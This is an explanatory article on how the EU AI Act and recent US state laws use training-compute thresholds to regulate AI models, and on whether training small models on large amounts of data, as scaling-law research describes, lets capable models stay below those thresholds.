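# Training compute thresholds and overtrained small models

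## Training compute thresholds and the laws that use them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations, above which a law or policy imposes requirements on an AI model or its developer. The European Union and California have thresholds in force, and New York and Illinois have enacted laws with thresholds that take effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators chose this measure because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. But computation is an indirect measure of risk, and developers have commercial reasons to build small, capable models, which cost less to run and fit on modest hardware. Whether thresholds miss dangerous models of that kind depends on how much computation it takes to train them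 and on what the laws count.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train it, a developer feeds it text split into tokens, each a word or part of one, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token. The model's average error at this task is called its loss. Most of the training happens in pretraining, a long run on broad data. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Running the finished model is called inference. Some developers keep the parameters, also called weights, on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them so that anyone can download and run the model, which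 is then called an open-weight model.

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into all this training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has traveled. Chip makers instead advertise speed, in FLOP per second. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. At that pace a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel.

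For pretraining, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters active for each token.

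A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 would take about 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the same calculation to several real but unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The second model is about a sixth the size of the first but took nearly twice the compute, so one cannot tell from a compute figure alone how large a model is or how much it costs to run.

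### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The act defines the lower tier without a number, but the Commission, which enforces this part of the act, gives one in its guidelines. It will generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute is "greater than 10^23 FLOP" and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and the criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech falls outside the tier, and a model under 10^23 FLOP falls inside it if it turns out to be broadly competent. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical of a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. This replaced an earlier figure, which the Commission changed after a public consultation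 because it decided that the academic and nonprofit research models among its original examples were unrepresentative.

Providers in this tier must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the documentation duty if they meet certain conditions.

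The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, which the act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The act leaves the detailed tests to later rules, but a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change this threshold. The cumulative total includes fine-tuning and other work that raises capabilities before release, though distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, has separate counting rules.

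A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. Developers book computing capacity well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance, to within 30%, and to send the notice before training ends if they can foresee crossing the threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

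The 10^25 FLOP threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can try to rebut. The provider must show, for instance with benchmark scores, that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission will not remove a model from the tier on the ground that safeguards have reduced its risks. It treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so a model trained with a little over 10^25 FLOP should become easier to argue out of the tier as newer models overtake it, even if the threshold in Article 51 never changes.

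### The American laws

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first American threshold. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. In California, the legislature passed SB 1047, a 2024 bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

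California succeeded on its second attempt with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has been in effect since January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total includes computing power the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The threshold is ten times the EU's, and some critics want it lowered to 10^25.

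Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Before or upon releasing such a model, a frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

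The act places heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenues, together with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do when they find them, and how they secure unreleased model weights. They must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in their transparency reports and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models. The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that crosses the 10^26 threshold has duties under the act but does not face that penalty.

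New York's RAISE Act is now close to California's law, but it originally combined the 10^26 figure with a second condition, compute costs above $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the cost condition and adopts California's definitions almost word for word, including the $500 million test. It also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and requires them to pay a share of the regulator's costs. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

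Illinois kept the same two numbers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act retains the 10^26 definition. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which no other state does.

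| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 (final version) | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| First official recommendations on updating the law | By January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

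The New York dates match those in Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, and the Illinois starting date comes from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois deadlines for incident reports and recommendations, and the 2028 start of the audits, come from the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

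### Why legislators chose compute

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of "frontier model". The criteria the department must weigh show fairly directly what the act's drafters wanted from a definition. They are whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether someone other than the developer can verify it.

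Compute does well on all of these. A developer can calculate it from the planned number of parameters and tokens, or from the number of chips, their speed, the hours they run and the share of their capacity in use. Both methods work before training starts, because companies have to budget for large runs anyway. On outside checks, Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model design. The Commission's reason for its own 10^23 criterion is that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily, so there is no need to set a separate limit for each.

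Compute thresholds also limit who has to comply. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. They describe the estimate as optimistic, and it leaves out staff and earlier experiments. Few startups or university groups spend that much on one model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues against critics who would measure dangerous capabilities directly. Without a cheap way to pick out models first, it says, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which only the largest companies could afford.

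This protection weakens with time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power per dollar of machine learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continues, a fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller companies. The $500 million revenue test in the state laws guards against this, at least for the costlier duties. The EU presumption has no revenue test, so protecting smaller companies there depends on the Commission using its power to amend the threshold.

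### A first filter

Heim and Koessler, who make the strongest academic case for thresholds, call compute only a "very crude proxy for risk". They describe how more training compute correlates with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these correlations is loose. Loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill appears abruptly, or even gets worse for a while. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack.

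Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should work as an initial filter that picks out the small group of models that deserve a closer look. Developers of models above the threshold should notify the government, test their models and assess the risks, and the test results should then determine which safeguards each model needs. A crude trigger like compute is acceptable for light, reversible duties, such as a notice or an evaluation, but heavier restrictions call for better evidence. Some precautions, such as security against theft, can start at the threshold, provided the developer may relax them once tests show that the model is not dangerous. Heim and Koessler would not tie most AI rules to compute at all, because discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and small models can violate copyright too.

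The state laws fit this picture reasonably well, since crossing 10^26 mostly obliges a company to disclose information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends them on similar grounds, as mandated transparency for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The EU act fits less well because it requires providers above 10^25 to mitigate risks as well as assess them. Heim and Koessler answer that the codes of practice under the act can and should vary the safeguards according to test results.

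However, this defense deals much better with false positives than with false negatives. Catching a harmless model takes some of the developer's time and money for tests, but if a dangerous model gets through, nobody has to run the tests that would reveal the danger. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks. They rely mainly on the claim that thresholds are hard to evade because, with architecture and training method held fixed, a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability. That claim is about total compute, and under the formula 6ND a developer can divide the same total between parameters and tokens in very different ways.

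### Models below the line

How much a missed model matters depends partly on what regulators can do about it afterward, which differs sharply between the EU and the American states.

In the EU the underlying test is capability, so a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the upper tier however little compute was used to train it. The weakness is that, unless the Commission adopts further rules, its guidelines base the duty to notify on compute figures alone. A company whose model matched the world's best after only 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have all the upper tier's duties except notification, and the Commission would have to discover the model by other means.

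The European Commission can designate a model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models in the upper tier. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, presents this power as a complement to the threshold. The Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the act, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and the number of users. For models that act as agents, the Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision, and it must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission can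 also change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms or hardware.

The state laws have no comparable procedure for a single model. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models trained with less than 10^26 operations. New York's reporting rules neither require nor encourage such reports. California's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, including one trained with far less than 10^26 operations. Like the reporting provisions, these protections do not apply to a company that has never crossed that threshold.

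Otherwise, officials in these states can mostly recommend changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking authority of New York's Department of Financial Services as broad, but the 10^26 figure is part of the statute's definition. California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

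## Why developers train small models on more data than is compute-optimal

A developer with a training budget of 6 × 10^23 FLOP can train a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, or one with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss for the budget. Overtraining means using many more tokens per parameter than that. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training data and does worse on new text. An overtrained model keeps getting better with more data, but its developer could have reached a lower loss by using the same compute to train a larger model. Developers overtrain anyway because a smaller model costs less to run each time someone uses it.

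### The Chinchilla experiments

Until 2022, developers used most of their additional compute to make models larger. An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

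Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this recommendation at DeepMind by training more than 400 models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of several fixed sizes for four different durations each, and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
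- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each. The smallest models had too few parameters and the largest ran out of budget after too few tokens, so the loss formed a valley with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the results.

All three methods gave roughly the same answer, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a model twice the size needs twice the data. This became a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

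Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during training, and a model performs best if the rate reaches its minimum just as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, regardless of training length. Shorter runs therefore performed worse than they could have, which distorted the estimate of how much additional data helps.

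To check their result at full scale, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, which had four times as many parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, and Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects. The team could compare only this one pair of large models, but the gap was wide, and Chinchilla also needed about a quarter of the compute to run.

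### The loss formula

The formula from the third method has become the standard tool for questions about model size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, and N and D mean the same as in 6ND. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model with unlimited data, because no model can always predict which of several sensible words a writer chose next. A/N^α is the additional loss from having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows, but more data cannot reduce it because it does not depend on D. B/D^β is the additional loss from training on a limited number of tokens, and only more data reduces it.

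The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the original data points from the colored dots in one of the DeepMind paper's figures and fitted the formula again. They noticed that the published constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which contradicted the other two methods. The DeepMind researchers confirmed the cause, which was that their fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer. Rounding made the error worse, since the paper gave β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849. The corrected version is:

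L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21% and doubling the tokens cuts the third by 22%. Because these reductions are nearly equal, model size and data should grow together. The optimum is around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. However, Besiroglu and colleagues find that for runs above 10^26 FLOP, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data.

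### The same loss from a smaller model

One can use the corrected formula to work out how much more data a smaller model needs to match a larger one. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

A model with this loss is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the size term from 0.0815 to 0.1037. To keep the same loss, the data term has to fall from 0.0752 to 0.0530, and this takes about 3.65 trillion tokens. The smaller model therefore needs 2.6 times the data. Since it has half the parameters, its training compute rises by only 30%. The same calculation for smaller models gives:

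| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 times |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 811 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 times |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | about 5,100 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 11.7 times |

Halving the model's size once takes relatively little extra training data, but the amount needed then climbs steeply as the model shrinks further. A 12-billion-parameter model would need about 1,300 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss. At 10.7 billion parameters, the size term alone equals all of Chinchilla's loss above E, so a model of that size or smaller cannot match Chinchilla on any amount of data.

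These figures depend heavily on the constants. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the same formula to nearly the same data with a somewhat different statistical method and gets exponents of 0.351 for parameters and 0.459 for tokens. Under this fit, more of Chinchilla's loss comes from limited size and less from limited data, so additional data can make up for less. The 35-billion-parameter model then needs 3.3 times Chinchilla's compute instead of 1.3 times, and the minimum size rises from about 11 billion to about 23 billion parameters. A 20-billion-parameter model could therefore never match Chinchilla's loss, however much data it was trained on. This second fit uses only runs below 10^21 FLOP, and Chinchilla took almost 600 times that much compute, so small differences in the exponents can have large effects at Chinchilla's scale.

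The general pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers. Whatever the constants, one term of the formula depends only on model size, so a model below some minimum size can't match a larger model's loss, however much data it is trained on. The training compute needed to match the larger model rises without limit as a developer approaches that minimum. An overtrained model also always takes more training compute than a compute-optimal model with the same loss, which matters for any law based on training compute.

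### When the additional training pays for itself

Inference takes about 2N FLOP per token, so a model that processes T tokens for its users over its lifetime uses this much compute in total:

6ND + 2NT

Both terms contain N, but the first is fixed once training ends, while the second grows for as long as people use the model. In the example above, the 35-billion-parameter model takes an additional 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and saves 7 × 10^10 FLOP on every token it serves, so it recovers the difference after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or around eight months at 10 billion tokens a day. Going from 35 billion down to 20 billion parameters takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training, which the smaller model recovers only after about 39 trillion tokens, or more than ten years at the same rate. The best size therefore depends on how much use the developer expects.

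Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Databricks turned this reasoning into a general method in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They fix the model's loss, a measure of its quality, and the number of tokens it will serve, then search for the parameter count N and number of training tokens D that minimize total compute. They prove that this problem has no general algebraic solution once serving compute is included, so they solve it numerically. Their calculations use the original Chinchilla constants, which overstate how much data a compute-optimal model needs, so their figures for individual models are less reliable than the trend.

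"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal: Accounting for Inference in Language Model Scaling Laws" finds that the Chinchilla split between model size and training data is close to the best when a model serves far fewer tokens than it saw in training. As use increases, the best model gets smaller. For a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data minimizes total compute, cutting it by 28%.

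The case for small models is stronger in dollars than in compute. Chips process training data in large batches and typically use 40% to 60% of their theoretical speed. When a model writes an answer, it produces tokens one after another, and the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, so utilization can fall to about 1%. An operation at inference can therefore cost far more than the same operation in training. Sardana and colleagues find that at 2 trillion served tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model uses only 1.3% more compute than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. At around 10 trillion served tokens, the cheapest model of that quality has 21.5 billion parameters and 27 trillion training tokens, and it cuts the combined cost of training and inference from $51.5 million to $23.8 million.

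The calculation makes the questionable assumptions that a developer can predict demand before training starts and that people use models of equal loss equally. The second assumption probably understates the case for small models, because they respond faster and may attract more users.

Many systems now generate several answers to a question and keep the best, which also favors training small models on more data. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) study how to train a model for this use. If the compute per question is fixed, a smaller model can make more attempts. They trained or collected 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Among models with the same training compute and the same compute per question, the best on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word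 of a passage, had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. It solved 49.9% of the questions, while the best compute-optimal model, with 455 million parameters, solved 27.3%. The small model also did better on the other seven tasks, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning.

This evidence is limited because all the models are tiny and some of the scores are close to zero, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on one set of science questions. The scoring also assumes that someone can recognize a right answer among the wrong ones. That is easy when a computer can check the answer, as with code that has tests, but hard for open-ended advice.

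### How well the formula holds at high ratios

Hoffmann and colleagues ran almost all their experiments at fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so they could not show that the formula still works for heavily overtrained models. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested it with 104 models, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter and on three different datasets. They rewrote the formula in terms of training compute C and the ratio M = D/N, on the assumption that α and β are equal:

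L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) C^−η

Here a, b and η are fitted constants. M affects only the factor in parentheses and C only the factor outside it, so training at a given ratio raises the reducible part of the loss (everything above E) by the same percentage at every scale. The measurements fit this well. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using small runs that together took 300 times less compute.

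They could also predict the same model's average error on 17 benchmark tasks, to within 3.6%. Their predictions for individual tasks were less reliable, with errors of up to 82% for one of the larger models. A smooth loss curve therefore indicates a model's general ability reasonably well but any particular skill poorly, and the risks that legislators worry about mostly come from particular skills.

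Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, and trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Its loss was still falling at the end. They found no evidence of a critical size below which a model cannot match a compute-optimal one. In 2023, Harm de Vries had estimated that size at about 30% of the compute-optimal size.

But a falling loss is only weak evidence against a minimum size. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues imply that a 150-million-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens could still lower its loss by about 0.07 with more data, so its loss curve should not be flat yet. About 0.69 of its loss would be due to its size, which no amount of data would remove. Refuting the minimum would require showing that a small model can reach the loss of a much larger one, which this experiment did not try to do.

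Another result from Sardana and colleagues suggests that the example above is, if anything, too favorable to small models. When they fitted the formula only to runs with ordinary ratios, it overestimated how much heavily overtrained models would gain from more data. No version of the fit described the longest runs of the smallest model well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds a related weakness using the original Chinchilla data. When fitted to small runs, the formula predicts large ones poorly, and its predictions get worse as the gap in compute grows. Overtraining clearly works at ratios in the hundreds and continues to help in the thousands, but the returns at the highest ratios are probably smaller than the formula implies.

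### What overtraining costs

Overtraining takes additional compute and can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was worse by up to 3 percentage points on a test of instruction following and about 2 on standard benchmarks, and performed only as well as a copy with half as much pretraining.

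"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" attributes the difficulty to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. In small models trained for the paper, random noise of a fixed size added to the parameters did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so a model that has trained for longer loses more of the abilities it gained in pretraining. At some point this loss outweighs the benefit of the additional data.

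It is not clear how general the problem is. Springer and colleagues did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but at about 430 tokens per parameter, that model was much less overtrained than OLMo-1B. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute much of the effect to lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which makes small changes to the model's parameters more harmful. They also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at several learning rates. Among models that learned the new task equally well, those fine-tuned at lower rates forgot less of their earlier abilities. If they are right, developers can avoid part of the damage with better settings, without giving up the additional data.

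There is a similar dispute about quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model takes up less memory. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and found that quantization after training does more damage the more data a model has seen. Their formula for the increase in loss is:

δ = C_T × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × e^(−P/γ_post)

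P is the number of bits per parameter, and the other constants are fitted. The exponents γ_D and γ_N are similar, so the damage from quantization depends mainly on tokens per parameter. The damage also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. Past a certain point, more pretraining makes the quantized model worse. This would be a serious problem for overtraining, because people who want small models often want to compress them too.

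Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the explanation that more training data itself makes quantization more damaging. They quantized hundreds of saved copies from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, the damage from quantization rose early, then stayed fairly steady for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant. It jumped only when the developers began to lower the rate. In their own experiments with a 160-million-parameter model, runs of 10 billion to 100 billion tokens ended with similar damage. They argue that the earlier study confused the effect of more data with that of the learning rate schedule. Their evidence is stronger on this point because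 it includes real models at the ratios of data to parameters that developers use. It suggests that developers can heavily overtrain a model and still compress it effectively.

Data may be the harder limit. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that further growth would require far more data than developers were using in 2022. Very small models are not much affected, because even at an extreme ratio of 10,000 tokens per parameter, a 150-million-parameter model needs only 1.5 trillion tokens. The limit matters more for medium-sized models, since a 35-billion-parameter model would need about 66 trillion tokens at 1,875 tokens per parameter. A developer could train on the same text several times, but neither Hoffmann and colleagues nor Sardana and colleagues repeated data in their experiments, so their results do not show how much a second or third pass would help.

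### Tokens per parameter since 2020

Meta started the shift toward overtraining with its first LLaMA models in 2023, and gave the lower cost of running small models as a reason. The smallest of these had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla ratio. Later models went much further:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
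| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 857 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 889 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
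| Apertus 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,667 |

Between LLaMA 7B and Llama 3 8B, the ratio of training tokens to parameters rose thirteenfold in about a year, while model size hardly changed. Sardana and colleagues caution against attributing all of the improvement to additional data, because Meta also changed the architecture and the quality of the training text.

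The smallest models have the highest ratios of training tokens to parameters. According to *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), the 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 14,800 per parameter. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines has a ratio of 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Not every small model of 2026 follows the trend. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a model about the size of SmolLM2's 360-million-parameter version, trained on just 72 billion tokens in less than 37 hours on a single machine with eight chips. It averaged 0.574 on a set of benchmarks, while the SmolLM2 model averaged 0.586 after training on 56 times as many tokens. A better training recipe made up for most of the difference in data, so raising the ratio of tokens to parameters is not the only way to improve a small model.

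## Whether overtraining keeps a capable model below the threshold

One argument against compute thresholds is that developers can stay under them by training small models on a great deal of data. In full, it goes like this:

1. Developers train small models on far more data than is compute-optimal.
2. Some of these models are capable enough to be dangerous.
3. Training them takes less compute than the legal thresholds.
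4. Overtraining therefore lets dangerous models escape the thresholds.

An overtrained model takes more training compute than a compute-optimal model with the same loss, so overtraining alone brings a model of a given quality closer to a threshold. Developers clearly overtrain, small models have become very capable, and most of them fall below the thresholds, but this does not show that overtraining keeps them there. When a capable model stays well below a threshold, the main reason must be something else, such as better data, better methods or help from a stronger model.

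### Smaller models at the frontier

Overtraining extends beyond models built for laptops. Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the leading models of late 2024 had far fewer parameters than GPT-4. Erdil put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and its successor GPT-4o at about 200 billion. OpenAI had not released these details, so Erdil inferred GPT-4o's size from its speed and price. OpenAI served it at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30. Erdil said the estimate could be off by a factor of two.

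Erdil gives several reasons why models became smaller, and overtraining is only one of them. Demand jumped after ChatGPT, so running costs began to matter more than training costs. Developers also distilled small models from large ones and stopped following the 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues. These changes affect training compute differently. Correcting the 2020 advice gives a better model for the same compute, and distillation can give a good small model with less compute. Overtraining uses more training compute to produce a model that is cheaper to run.

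Overtraining brings a model of a given size closer to a compute threshold, as with Meta's 70-billion-parameter models, which Erdil uses as an example. Meta trained the Llama 2 version on 2 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 version on 15 trillion. Training compute rose from 8.4 × 10^23 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or from 8% to 63% of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

### How capable small models have become

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organization RAND, tracks how large an open model had to be to beat a given average score on six benchmarks. Puri used scores for more than 5,000 models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The size needed to beat 35% fell about tenfold in a year. A score of 35% was middling, since the best model on the leaderboard had 52%, and Puri accepts that some developers may have tuned their models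 to the benchmarks.

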